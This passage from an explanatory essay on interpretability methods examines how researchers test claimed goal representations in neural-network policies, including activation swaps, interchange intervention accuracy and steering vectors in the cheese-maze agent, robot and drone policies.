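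The choice of donors may also have weakened the effect. The paper's description suggests that each channel had its own donor mazes, whereas Mini and colleagues' blog post describes one donor for all eleven channels. With separate donors, each random-place swap would have marked up to eleven different squares at once, and the marks would have competed with each other.

Mini and colleagues still think the resampling results are fairly good evidence for their diagram, especially the pictures of individual mazes. I give more weight to the results at the 200 decision squares, because the cheese can make a difference there. However, they report no figure for random channels at those squares. If the eleven channels are unusually influential, some of the 40% could reflect that influence rather than the position of the cheese, although the same influence should also have raised the 11%.

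### How often would moving the real cheese matter?

To interpret the 40%, we need to know how often the top action changes when the cheese itself moves, which Mini and colleagues don't report. That rate must be well below 100%, because many moves of the cheese leave the best step the same. In the first 7 × 7 maze, the cheese could move to 29 free squares, not counting D. For 7 of them, the path from D still starts with a step to the right. A mouse that always went for the cheese would therefore change its first step in only 22 of the 29 cases, or 76%, while a mouse that always went for the corner would never change it.

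Swapping the eleven channels would have nearly the same effect as moving the real cheese if moving it changed the action in 45% of mazes, and about half the effect if moving it changed the action in 80%. Moving the cheese may well change the action in more than 40% of mazes, since the retargeting experiments suggest that other channels also carry the cheese's position.

The cleanest comparison would use the same maze as both donor and target, with the mouse on the same square and only the cheese moved. The later layers receive only the 128 channels, so replacing all 128 would have exactly the same effect as moving the cheese. Replacing eleven would produce some part of that effect, which differences in walls or maze size could not explain. The test should also check that the action changes to the one the policy takes when the cheese is actually in the donor's position, because a swap that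 only disrupted the network would change actions too.

Scores from causal scrubbing have a similar problem. A few months after the method came out, one of its developers commented on the post that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret its percentages. They couldn't tell whether a middling score meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. They proposed judging explanations partly by whether people could use them for something else, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail. In a later review, a Redwood Research author wrote that such results had led the team to abandon interpretability research, because no explanation of a realistic network seemed close to faithful.

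### Used, needed, enough

An experimenter can replace a feature, remove it, or keep it while changing everything else. The three tests answer different questions:

| Test | Question | What Mini and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the feature with values from another maze | Does the policy use it? | Yes, for all eleven channels |
| Remove the feature | Does the policy need it? | Only for channel 55, judged by eye |
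| Keep the feature and scramble everything else | Is it enough? | No such test |

The answers can differ when several parts of a network hold the same information. Suppose two channels both mark the cheese, and the mouse heads for the strongest mark in either. Removing one channel changes nothing, so the policy doesn't need it. But a stronger false mark in either channel would lead the mouse astray, so the policy uses both. Grietzer saw a slight effect when he set channel 55 to zero, as one would expect if other channels held the same information. That result is therefore weak evidence of how much the policy relies on all eleven channels together.

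Testing whether the channels are enough takes some care. Scrambling all of the other 117 would also destroy the information about walls and the mouse's own position, and then the mouse couldn't go anywhere sensible. One should remove only what those channels hold about the cheese, for instance by taking their values from the same maze without the cheese. Mixing the two versions of a maze gives four runs, which could turn out like this (the probabilities are invented):

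| Eleven channels from | Other 117 channels from | Probability of the step towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Maze with cheese | 0.55 |
| Maze without cheese | Maze with cheese | 0.45 |
| Maze with cheese | Maze without cheese | 0.35 |
| Maze without cheese | Maze without cheese | 0.10 |

The presence of the cheese raises the probability by 0.45. Removing the cheese information from the eleven channels takes away 0.10 of this increase, or 22%. Restoring only that information brings back 0.25, or 56%. So one could give either percentage as the channels' share of the cheese's effect, depending on whether one measures the loss without their information or the gain from it alone. The gap between the two figures would show that the other 117 channels hold much of the same information.

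Researchers have run versions of the sufficiency test on language models. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit, a small part of a network, to explain how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value and checked whether the model could still do the task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* lists their three criteria for a good circuit as faithfulness, minimality and completeness. Completeness here means that the circuit includes all the redundant parts that do the same job, and is unrelated to the completeness score used above for predictions.

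In the Sokoban experiments, edits to the path channels show that the agent uses them. The agent also solved fewer levels after Taufeeque and colleagues removed the channels' stored values, which shows that it needs those values. In the language model studied by Arghal and colleagues, replacing one layer's activations never changed the move. This doesn't rule out that the model uses that layer, because the other layers still held the original information.

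### Interchange intervention accuracy

Counting changed actions ignores which action the policy changes to. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) takes this into account by comparing the network with an explicit algorithm that has gone through the same swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines it as the proportion of input pairs for which the two then agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[F(oᵢ; Z ← Z(cᵢ)) = H(oᵢ; V ← V(cᵢ))]

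Here oᵢ is the original input and cᵢ is the donor. F is the network's output after we set the feature Z to its value on the donor, and H is the algorithm's output after we set its variable V in the same way. For the maze agent, Z could be the eleven channels, V the position of the cheese, and the algorithm the rule "take the first step towards the cheese". IIA is then action agreement measured after a swap.

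Suppose the target is again the first 7 × 7 maze with the mouse on D, and five swaps give these invented results:

| Cheese in the donor maze | Algorithm's action | Network's action | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right, as in the target | Right | Right | Yes |
| Bottom row, third square | Right | Right | Yes |
| Top right | Up | Up | Yes |
| Top left | Left | Up | No |
| Left column, just above the start | Left | Right | No |

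The IIA is 3/5, or 60%. But a network that did not use the channels would move right every time and still score 40%. Only the last three swaps require a different action, and the network takes the required action in one of them. As with forced moves, it is best to report the score separately for the pairs where the feature should change the action.

A single score also doesn't show where the account works. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes grouping inputs by which pairs can exchange activations with the expected result, then training a classifier to predict a new input's group. For the maze agent, an overall IIA of 60% could mean that swaps work for nearly every donor with the cheese near the training region and for hardly any others.

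### Can a flexible enough mapping fit anything?

The eleven channels are ready-made parts of the network, but a feature could also be a direction in activation space or a more complicated pattern. To look for such features, researchers first convert the activations into new coordinates using a function called an alignment map. They swap some of the coordinates, then convert the full set back into activations. They usually train the map to maximize the IIA.

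*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, this procedure can match any algorithm to any network. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that suitable activations at each layer can produce any output, and that the network solves the task. For example, the map could work like a giant lookup table that identifies the whole maze, including the cheese's position, from the activations. After the coordinate labelled "cheese position" is swapped, the map looks up the action that the algorithm would take and returns activations that make the network take it. The IIA is perfect, but the map selected the action, and the later layers may not use the cheese's position when the network runs normally.

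Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible map, the IIA was close to 100% at every stage of training, and even before training, when the network's weights were random. The model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. On a simpler task, checking whether pairs of vectors are equal, flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% in untrained networks. For one algorithm, the IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map, which the researchers attribute to their maps not being flexible enough.

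One of two ways to make the score meaningful again is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the IIA followed the language model's performance much more closely and approached 100% only once training was complete. They don't regard this as a full solution, because networks may store some information non-linearly, and because even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

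The other check is to test the map on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on other inputs. The flexible map's IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. An ordinary held-out set would not have revealed this, because the maps had done well on unseen examples with familiar names.

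Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an old debate in philosophy. Some philosophers proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's steps. Critics replied that almost any system would qualify if the mapping could be chosen freely enough. Geiger and colleagues hold that the mapping must also get the effects of interventions right, and that loose constraints on it may still allow too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that such questions are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction.

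The objection has little force against the 40% and 11% figures for the maze agent, because nobody trained a map to produce them. The only choice was which channels to swap. But there are about 2.4 quadrillion ways to choose 11 of the 128 channels, so a researcher who searched for the set with the best swap results would need to confirm those results in new mazes, preferably with the cheese in positions the search had not covered. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the score comes from the search itself.

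## Steering the agent to a chosen target

Steering tests a counterfactual prediction: if a feature represents the agent's target, setting it to X should make the agent act as it would if the target were X. Unlike swapping activations between mazes, steering requires knowing how the channels encode the cheese's position, because the researcher writes the new values by hand.

The mouse often walks past real cheese. Wherever it would do so, an accurate edit should make it walk past the imaginary cheese too, so the agent should not always go to X. Counting how often the agent reaches X is easier, but that score also depends on how much X attracts the agent and how well it can get there.

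### One activation out of 32,768

Mini and colleagues steered the mouse through channel 55 as follows:

1. Choose a target square and find the matching activation in the channel's 16 × 16 grid. A square three quarters of the way across the game grid matches an activation three quarters of the way across the channel.
2. Run the network on the current image, up to the layer that contains the channel.
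3. Set that one activation to +5.5 and leave the layer's other 32,767 activations as they are.
4. Run the remaining layers, let the mouse take an action, and repeat with the next image.

In three of the four example mazes, the mouse ignored the real cheese and went to the marked place. In the fourth, the edit failed. Each activation covers more than one square, so the edit marks a small area rather than an exact square.

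They also marked the target in all eleven cheese-tracking channels, using a weaker value of +1.0, and in seven of those channels, using +2.3. The seven exclude channel 42, where single-channel edits had worked only in certain parts of the maze. They adjusted the strength of the single-channel and eleven-channel edits to steer the mouse better, and tuned the single-channel value of +5.5 by hand on one maze.

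### How directly the mouse walks to the target

To score an edit, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square of the maze in turn, and computed the normalized path probability:

P_path(s_t | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

Here s₀ is the mouse's starting square, s_t is the target, and the a's are the t steps of the shortest path between them. The product in brackets is the probability that the mouse follows this path without pausing. Taking the t-th root converts it into a typical probability per step, so that squares don't score low merely because they are far away.

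In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average probability per step over all squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with the edit to all eleven channels. The difference compounds with every step, so a direct walk of ten steps has a probability of 0.647¹⁰ = 0.013 with the first edit and 0.695¹⁰ = 0.026, twice as high, with the second. Both figures are low partly because a walk doesn't count as direct if the mouse pauses even once on the way to the target.

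Forced moves distort this score too. Suppose a path has ten steps. The mouse takes the right step with probability 0.95 on the nine where it has no real choice, but with probability only 0.05 at the turn-off to the target. It will walk directly to the target about 3% of the time, yet the normalized path probability is 0.71, higher than either of the averages above. If an edit raises the probability at the turn-off to 0.95, the score rises only to 0.95, while the chance of a direct walk rises to 60%.

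### Moving the real cheese

For comparison with the two averages, Mini and colleagues computed the same score for the unedited policy, once with no cheese in the maze and once with real cheese on the target square. They show the results as heatmaps of the maze. Real cheese drew the mouse to the target square better than any of the edits did.

If the policy got all its information about the cheese's position from the eleven channels, marking a target in them should work about as well as moving the cheese there. It works less well, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains other cheese-seeking circuits that they haven't found.

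Part of the gap could also arise because a mark written by hand only crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces. In channel 55, for example, real cheese also produces negative values elsewhere in the grid, and each of the other channels has its own typical pattern and strength. Swapping the eleven channels within one maze, as described earlier, would separate the two causes, because the swap copies the full pattern.

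One can express the comparison as a share:

R = (P_edit − P_none) / (P_cheese − P_none)

where the three scores are for the edit, for no edit and for real cheese. With invented scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, R is 0.5, so the edit has half the effect of real cheese. This is completeness again, with real cheese as the ceiling. To avoid the distortion from forced moves, it is better to calculate R from the probability of the right step at the turn-off than from the whole path.

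In 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that the seven-channel edit also steered the mouse less well to targets far from the path between the start and the top-right corner. The unedited mouse seldom strays far from that path either, so they also divided the score with the edit by the score without it. This ratio averaged above 1 at every distance, so the edit makes the mouse more likely to head for distant targets, though it often still doesn't reach them.

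It remains unclear whether the edit itself becomes less effective with distance. In the regression described earlier, real cheese also attracted the mouse less when it was far from the corner, so an accurate imitation of cheese should show the same decline. If R stayed constant with distance, the decline would reflect the agent's own preferences, whereas a falling R would mean that the edit reproduced less of real cheese's effect at greater distances.

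### Why an edit can work for the wrong reason

Even an R of 1 would show only that the edit can produce the behaviour, not that the agent normally produces it in the same way. An edit can push activations outside their normal range. If real cheese never raised channel 55 above 3, for example, setting it to +5.5 would show how the later layers respond to a signal they never normally receive. Recording the channel's peak in many mazes and repeating the test with values from that range would settle this concern.

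An edit can also work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Of its three hidden units, H1 and H3 equal x, and H2 is always zero. The output is 2 × H2 + H3, so H1 has no effect on it, and because H2 is zero, the output equals H3.

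Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in a value from a run with input 5. The researcher replaces only the component along a chosen direction v, a vector of length 1:

new activations = old activations + (p_donor − p_old) v

where each p is the length of that run's activations along v. Now let v point halfway between H1 and H2, so v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The donor's p is 5/√2 and the old one is 1/√2, so the patch adds 2 to H1 and 2 to H2:

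| Run | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The direction passes the steering test because the patched network behaves exactly as if its input were 5, although the patch never touched H3. The direction is half H1, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and half H2, which affects the output but never varies in normal runs.

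Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in a language model that had to work out which of two people receives an object. They used gradient descent to adjust a direction step by step until patching it had the desired effect, and the result seemed to encode the order of the names. But it lay in an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are probably common in MLP layers. They consider patches to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, less prone to the problem.

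Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues test for illusory directions by keeping only the part of a direction that can affect later layers and checking whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to H3, which plainly carries the signal. A patch along H3 gives an output of 5, but a patch along the part the test keeps gives only 1.8, so even H3 would count as illusory. However, rescaling that part to length 1 before patching, as the patching formula assumes, brings the output back to 5. With this rescaling, almost any starting direction would give 5, so this small network can't show whether the test works.

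Wu and colleagues' criticism of the language model experiment is stronger. The directions in MLP layers changed the model's answer to the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a patch shifted the model's preference between the two names. The evidence that real networks often contain convincing false directions is therefore weaker than the toy example suggests. But H2 is zero in every normal run, so it can't explain anything the toy network normally does, whatever the effect is called.

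The edit to channel 55 is less open to this objection. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) lists safeguards that include patching in the residual stream and not choosing directions for the size of their effect. The maze channels are residual channels, and Mini and colleagues picked them because they visibly follow the cheese. Channel 55 also varies in normal runs, and swapping natural values into the eleven channels changed the mouse's choices.

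Another risk is that researchers adjust an edit until it works. They have little room to do this when they tune only the edit's strength on a single maze, but they have more with some newer methods, which fit a whole vector or compute a new edit at every step.

### Steering towards preferences the agent never had

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) studied a small network in a grid world where an upper and a lower route lead to the same goal. They trained the network to reach the goal by either route, and it took the upper one with probability 0.43. They then edited its activations to try to make it prefer the upper route.

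A common steering method averages the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over examples of the unwanted behaviour. That fails here because the network has no memory. On the starting square it receives the same observation whichever route it is about to take, so the activations are identical and their difference is zero. Differences appear only once the agent is on one of the routes, and by then they reflect where it is. (The maze agent's cheese vector avoids this problem because it compares two different images.)

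Policy gradient steering works out which change in the activations would make the wanted actions more probable:

v = E[(G − b) ∇_h log π(a | o)]

h stands for the activations to edit, a for the action taken on observation o, and G for the score of what follows, which is +1 for success by the upper route and −1 for success by the lower one. The baseline b reduces random variation. The gradient ∇_h log π(a | o) is the direction to move h to make action a more probable. The researchers average these directions, weighted by their scores, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations at every step.

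| Method | Probability of the upper route |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 |
| Random vector | 0.45 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.41 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 |
| Further training of the network's weights | 0.86 |

By the usual standard this is a clear success, but the vector may hold something simpler than a preference for a route. Poupart and colleagues also publish the action probabilities on every square, for vectors fitted to one example of each route. On the starting square, the probability of going up rose from 0.42 to 0.73. In the top-right square, where the agent has to go down to reach the goal, the probability of going down fell from 0.93 to 0.75, and the probability of going up, against the edge, rose from 0.05 to 0.19. This looks like a general push upwards, which in the terms used earlier is a move. Poupart and colleagues warn that an effect on behaviour doesn't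 by itself establish what a vector means. Training also gave the network no reason to prefer either route, so the 0.82 can't be evidence that it already contained such a preference.

In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that had learned by reinforcement learning to fly a team of eight simulated drones to their goals without collisions. They froze this policy and used a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to describe each set of its activations as a combination of a few active features. They then used reinforcement learning to train another network that edits selected features at every step. It replaces each selected feature's value ℓ with mℓ + c, choosing the gain m and the offset c to suit the current situation.

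In one task, the drones had to avoid surveillance cameras, which were absent from the base policy's training. The edits reduced the number of times a camera had a drone in view from 3,597 to 1,151 per episode, and 91.2% of the drones still reached their goals safely, compared with 92.4% before. Das and colleagues state that the base policy's activations don't directly represent camera avoidance. The second network received information about the cameras and used the base policy's features to fly the drones around them. Because the second network supplied the goal, its success is very little evidence of what the base policy was pursuing.

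In another task, the drones had to keep a square formation. The formation error was 0.280 for the unedited policy and 0.284 when the activations passed through the autoencoder without edits, so the autoencoder alone had almost no effect on the error. The learned edits reduced the error to 0.086, whereas a constant push along one feature raised it to 0.466. The method evidently depends on choosing new edits as the drones move.

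### One word in a robot's instruction

In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) edited features that relate to a goal more directly. They used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their version had already been fine-tuned for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and they describe no reinforcement learning. In one scene, the instruction is to pick up the black bowl on the stove and put it on a plate, while another black bowl stands on a wooden cabinet. The researchers left the instruction unchanged and edited only the activations at the word "stove". They set 16 features associated with "stove" to zero and gave 16 features associated with "wooden cabinet" the values they normally have at those words.

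They used two types of sparse autoencoder, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. As a control, they set the original word's features to zero as before but wrote the new values into 16 randomly chosen features, with three random draws per scene. These are the numbers of runs, out of 20, in which the robot completed the other task after edits to the first of the model's layers:

| Change of goal | BatchTopK, chosen features | BatchTopK, random | Matryoshka, chosen features | Matryoshka, random |
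|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on stove → bowl on cabinet | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0–5 |
| Bowl on cabinet → bowl on stove | 8 | 0 | 19 | 1–15 |
| Soup → dressing | 20 | 0–1 | 13 | 0–15 |
| Cream cheese → soup | 19 | 5–14 | 13 | 11–13 |
| Ketchup → barbecue sauce | 20 | 0–1 | 15 | 4–7 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | 16 | 3–4 | 10 | 10–17 |

In three scenes, the chosen BatchTopK features redirected the robot every time, while random ones almost never did. With the Matryoshka autoencoder, random edits redirected it in up to 17 runs out of 20, more than the chosen features did in the same scene. Without the random control, 10 successes out of 20 for butter and tomato sauce would have looked like moderate evidence for those features. The random Matryoshka edits were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the change the other word produces. Edits of that size can apparently send the robot to the other object without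 carrying any information about it.

The model often ignores its instructions. In the bowl tasks, it succeeded in 61 of 100 runs with no instruction. Perales Valdes and Garg therefore kept only bowl scenes where it succeeded in at most three of ten runs without an instruction, and scenes with other objects where changing the instruction always changed the robot's target. As a comparison, equivalent to the real cheese, they gave the unedited model the other instruction. It completed that task in 19 or 20 of 20 runs, so their best edits had nearly the full effect of changing the instruction.

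Although these features could be used to control the robot, it rarely depended on any single one. The researchers removed one feature at a time in 40 tests, 32 of them on features associated with the goal word and 8 on random features. In 39 tests, the robot still completed its original task at least 80% of the time. The exception was a feature related to "stove" that was as active on the camera images as on the word. Removing it reduced success in one scene to below 20%, but when it was removed only at the word, the robot still succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. As with the cheese-tracking channels, many features seem to share the same information.

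Steering did not depend on the autoencoder either. A fixed vector, the average difference between the activations for the two words, redirected the robot in 5 to 9 runs out of 10, or in 8 to 10 when doubled. Random vectors of the same size never redirected it.

The researchers also replaced the goal words' activations directly, layer by layer. This worked up to layer 6 when the words described a location, but only up to layer 2 when they named an object. Replacing the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images as well worked up to layer 13. The information about the goal had probably spread from the goal words to other parts of the input by the later layers. A researcher who edited only the goal words at layer 10 would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented its goal there.

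### A policy with a known direction input

In all these cases, researchers had to infer what a feature represents. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) built a policy that receives the direction of its target as an input, so researchers know in advance what that input represents. They can use this policy to check the steering test itself.

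They trained the policy by contrastive reinforcement learning. A critic learns to distinguish places the agent later reached from other places, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates as leading to the target. In the process, the critic learns an encoder ψ that assigns each place a point in an abstract space. For an agent at place p with target y, the policy receives the distance and direction between the two points:

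r = ‖ψ(y) − ψ(p)‖ and d = (ψ(y) − ψ(p)) / r

The researchers then changed only the direction d in trained policies. In a U-shaped maze, a wheeled robot reached its goal in 45.8% of runs with the correct d and in 0.2% with d reversed. In a task where a robot pushes a puck, reversing d lowered success from 35.9% to 2.9%. The robot still touched the puck often, so the reversal affected where it pushed the puck much more than its ability to reach the puck.

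Even with an input that certainly specifies where to go, the policy succeeds in only 45.8% of runs, because the robot isn't skilled enough to do better. A steering score of 45% for this policy would therefore be close to perfect. The reversal shows that the policy uses the direction, but not that one can send the robot anywhere else, because the researchers scored only arrivals at the original goal.

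In a simpler maze, Swaminathan and colleagues also replaced the final goal with the halfway point of the shortest route. The agent's action should stay much the same, because the right first move is the same for both goals. They compared the actions under the original and replacement goals using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.79 for the halfway point and −0.07 for a point equally far away but off the route.

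The maze agent allows the same kind of test. When the mouse is on D in the first 7 × 7 maze, a mark two squares to the right of D should send it right, just as a mark on C does. If the nearer mark made the mouse go up instead, the edit would not have the same effect as moving the cheese.

### Controls for a steering score

These experiments suggest several controls, and the work on channel 55 already includes some of them:

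| Control | What it guards against | In the maze experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The same targets without an edit | The agent would have gone there anyway | Done |
| The real target moved to the same places | Mistaking the agent's preferences or lack of skill for a fault in the feature | Done |
| Random edits of the same size in the same layer | Any large disturbance would have the same effect | Not among the conditions compared |
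| Values from the feature's normal range | Later layers are responding to a signal they never normally receive | Done for swaps between mazes |
| New situations after tuning | The researchers adjusted the edit until it worked | Tuned on one maze, tested on 100 |
| Targets that call for the same next step | The edit pushes the agent in some general direction | Not scored separately |

Researchers should test several random edits, because their effects vary widely. In the soup scene, one set of random Matryoshka features never redirected the robot, while another redirected it in 15 of 20 runs. Researchers should also match each random edit to the real edit in size and report how both compare with the change that a real target produces.

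The missing control for the maze agent would be easy to add by writing +5.5 at the target's position in each of the 117 channels that don't visibly track the cheese, one at a time. Suppose the mouse takes the turn-off to the target with probability 0.30 without an edit, 0.50 with the edit to channel 55, and 0.40 on average with the same edit to one of the other channels. Then only half of the 0.20 increase from editing channel 55 would be specific to that channel.

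## Agents with more than one goal

An agent may have two goals that call for different actions. In that case, the features that represent those goals can't fully explain its choices, because a full explanation must also specify which goal the agent follows in each situation.

Suppose a lamp hangs beside the first 7 × 7 maze above. When the lamp is lit, the mouse on D always goes right, towards the cheese. When it is dark, the mouse always goes up, towards the corner. The lamp is lit on half of the visits. A researcher has found one feature that marks the cheese perfectly and another that marks the corner perfectly, but doesn't know about the lamp:

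| What the account includes | Correct predictions in 100 visits to D |
|---|---|
| Position of the cheese | 50 |
| Positions of the cheese and the corner | 50 |
| Both positions and the rule about the lamp | 100 |

The two features narrow the mouse's options to right and up, but a prediction of which one it chooses will be right only half the time. With four equally likely goals in four directions, predictions from perfect features would be wrong three times in four.

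The steering test would not reveal the gap. Moving the mark in the cheese feature would have the same effect as moving the real cheese, redirecting the mouse whenever the lamp was lit and never when it was dark. The account would still do no better than chance at D.

For the maze agent, the three distances in the regression above roughly substitute for the lamp. Mini and colleagues did not trace how the network turns such distances into a choice, but they found two edits that shift the balance between the cheese and the corner.

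### The cheese vector

The first edit compares the network's activations on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without:

v_cheese = h(maze, cheese, mouse at start) − h(maze, no cheese, mouse at start)

Here h stands for all 32,768 activations in the layer that contains the eleven cheese-tracking channels. Mini and colleagues add α × v_cheese to that layer at every step, wherever the mouse is. Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector. If a layer had only two activations, and they were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector would be (1, 1), and subtracting it would turn activations of (4, 2) into (3, 1).

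In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square, while adding it had no noticeable effect. Other values of α made little difference. Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations made the policy somewhat incoherent, so the size of the disturbance to the layer does not by itself explain why the mouse ignored the cheese.

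Turner later repeated the subtraction on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on every network that ever takes a detour to reach the cheese, although the result for *n* = 2 was ambiguous because that agent rarely does. The *n* = 1 agent ignores the cheese even without the subtraction.

### Does the mouse want the cheese less, or not see it?

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector blinds the network to cheese at one place in the picture. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in the same place, whereas a vector that lowered the mouse's general interest in cheese should work wherever the cheese is. Mini and colleagues found the first pattern in the mazes they tried. The vector from one maze made the mouse ignore the cheese in a second maze with cheese at the same position, but had no effect in a third, where the cheese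 was elsewhere. It still worked when the cheese was shifted by about two squares.

They also compared the subtraction with removing the cheese from the picture. In two of the mazes they show, the mouse behaved the same way in both cases. In another it didn't, so they regard "hides the cheese" as a good but incomplete description of what the subtraction does.

A reader of the blog post thought this result was unsurprising, because subtracting the same difference from the input picture would erase the cheese, and a layer that mostly decodes the picture should respond similarly. The reader proposed trying the subtraction at later and later layers. The layer where it stopped working would be where the agent had begun to plan its moves.

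When the mouse is on the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese, by simple algebra. Turner and his colleagues point out that this no longer holds once the mouse has moved, because they computed the vector with the mouse at the start. But it fails only for activations that depend on both the mouse and the cheese. In this network, each object affects activations only up to about eight squares away, so if the cheese is more than about sixteen rows or columns from both the starting square and the mouse, no activation depends on both, and the subtraction still removes the cheese exactly. That can happen only in the larger mazes. When the cheese is closer, the result is an approximation, which may be why some mazes showed differences.

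The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that this layer represents the cheese in a way that a simple subtraction can remove, but much less evidence about how strongly the agent is motivated to get the cheese. In the *n* = 14 network, the mouse weakly avoided the cheese after the subtraction. This fits the blindness explanation badly, because a mouse that couldn't see the cheese would have no reason to avoid it. Turner suggests that a smaller multiple of the vector might work better for that network.

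### The top-right vector

Turner's second edit came from an observation by Grietzer. Mazes differ in size and layout, so the highest reachable square on the right is often some way from the extreme top right of the picture. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when a path leads all the way there. Turner therefore opened such a path in a maze and took the difference:

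v_top-right = h(maze with the path, mouse at start) − h(original maze, mouse at start)

(The main text of the paper has the two mazes the other way round, but its appendix and Turner's post agree on this order.)

Across 100 mazes, adding this vector made the mouse more likely to step towards the corner at the decision square. In one maze, where the mouse normally settles in a dead end below the corner, it went all the way up to the corner. In that maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect, adding the whole vector had a large one, adding five times the vector had little further effect, and adding twenty times the vector broke the policy. The effect was usually smaller in small mazes, and one small maze showed none.

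Subtracting the vector did not drive the mouse away from the corner. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

The vector often worked in other mazes too, but not always. In one, the mouse went up and then right but didn't quite reach the corner. In another, Turner took the vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, and the mouse went to the middle of the large maze. If the small maze sits in the centre of the game grid, its top-right corner is near the middle of a large maze. The vector would then represent a place in the picture, much like the marks in the cheese-tracking channels, and that place would usually be in the top right of the maze.

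Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and got both effects. He and his colleagues were surprised that the two vectors did not interfere with each other. The result is less surprising if each vector mainly changes the activations around one place, because the two changes would then hardly overlap when the cheese is far from the corner.

### Why each vector works in only one direction

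On the starting square, one can work out exactly which activations each edit produces:

| Edit | Resulting activations, mouse at start | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Those of the same maze without cheese | Less cheese-seeking |
| Add the cheese vector | The cheese's effect, counted twice | None |
| Add the top-right vector | Those of the same maze with a path to the extreme top right | More corner-seeking |
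| Subtract the top-right vector | The effect of a missing path, removed again | None |

The two edits that work produce activations like those from mazes the network could encounter, while the other two produce activations that may not match any maze. This suggests an explanation close to Grietzer's, in which the later layers may respond to whether a place has cheese or an open path, and not to how strongly the activations signal it. If so, doubling the signal for cheese that the network already detects would change nothing, and neither would removing a path that isn't there.

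Mini and colleagues also hypothesize that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top-right corner, and that the top-right vector raises it. Subtracting the vector should then normally lower the priority, so the failed subtraction counts against this hypothesis unless the priority is already at its minimum in the original maze. That is unlikely, because the mouse often goes to the top right in unedited mazes.

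Two further experiments could test the simple explanation by adding the cheese vector to a maze without cheese, and by subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that already has a path to the extreme top right. Both edits would imitate possible mazes, so if the simple explanation is right, they should work even when the mouse is well away from the start.

In both cases, the asymmetry limits what the vectors can measure, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks a goal. A researcher who had only added the cheese vector might have concluded that this layer has no influence on cheese-seeking.

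### The goal without channels

Mini and colleagues claim to have found circuits for only one of the agent's goals. They list eleven channels that follow the cheese and none that represents the corner. The top-right vector changes the whole layer, so it doesn't show which parts matter. But repeating the search that led to channel 55, with the top-right vector in place of the cheese vector, might reveal channels for the corner.

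The agent may not have a corner goal. The team came to see its goals as richer than "get the cheese" plus "go to the corner", partly because of mazes like the one with the dead end. They still think the agent has some kind of top-right goal, but one that doesn't always lead it to the top-right corner.

A later experiment by another researcher placed the agent in an empty maze of 15 × 15 squares, with no inner walls and no cheese. An agent with a simple corner goal should head for the top right from every square. This one did so only near the edges and corners, and in the middle its direction looked arbitrary. Training never included a maze without inner walls, so the result may reveal little about how the agent behaves in normal mazes. But it would also fit an agent that has learned which way to turn in corridors and at edges and has no representation of the corner. The channels for "up"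 and "right" in the last convolutional layer would also be consistent with this explanation.

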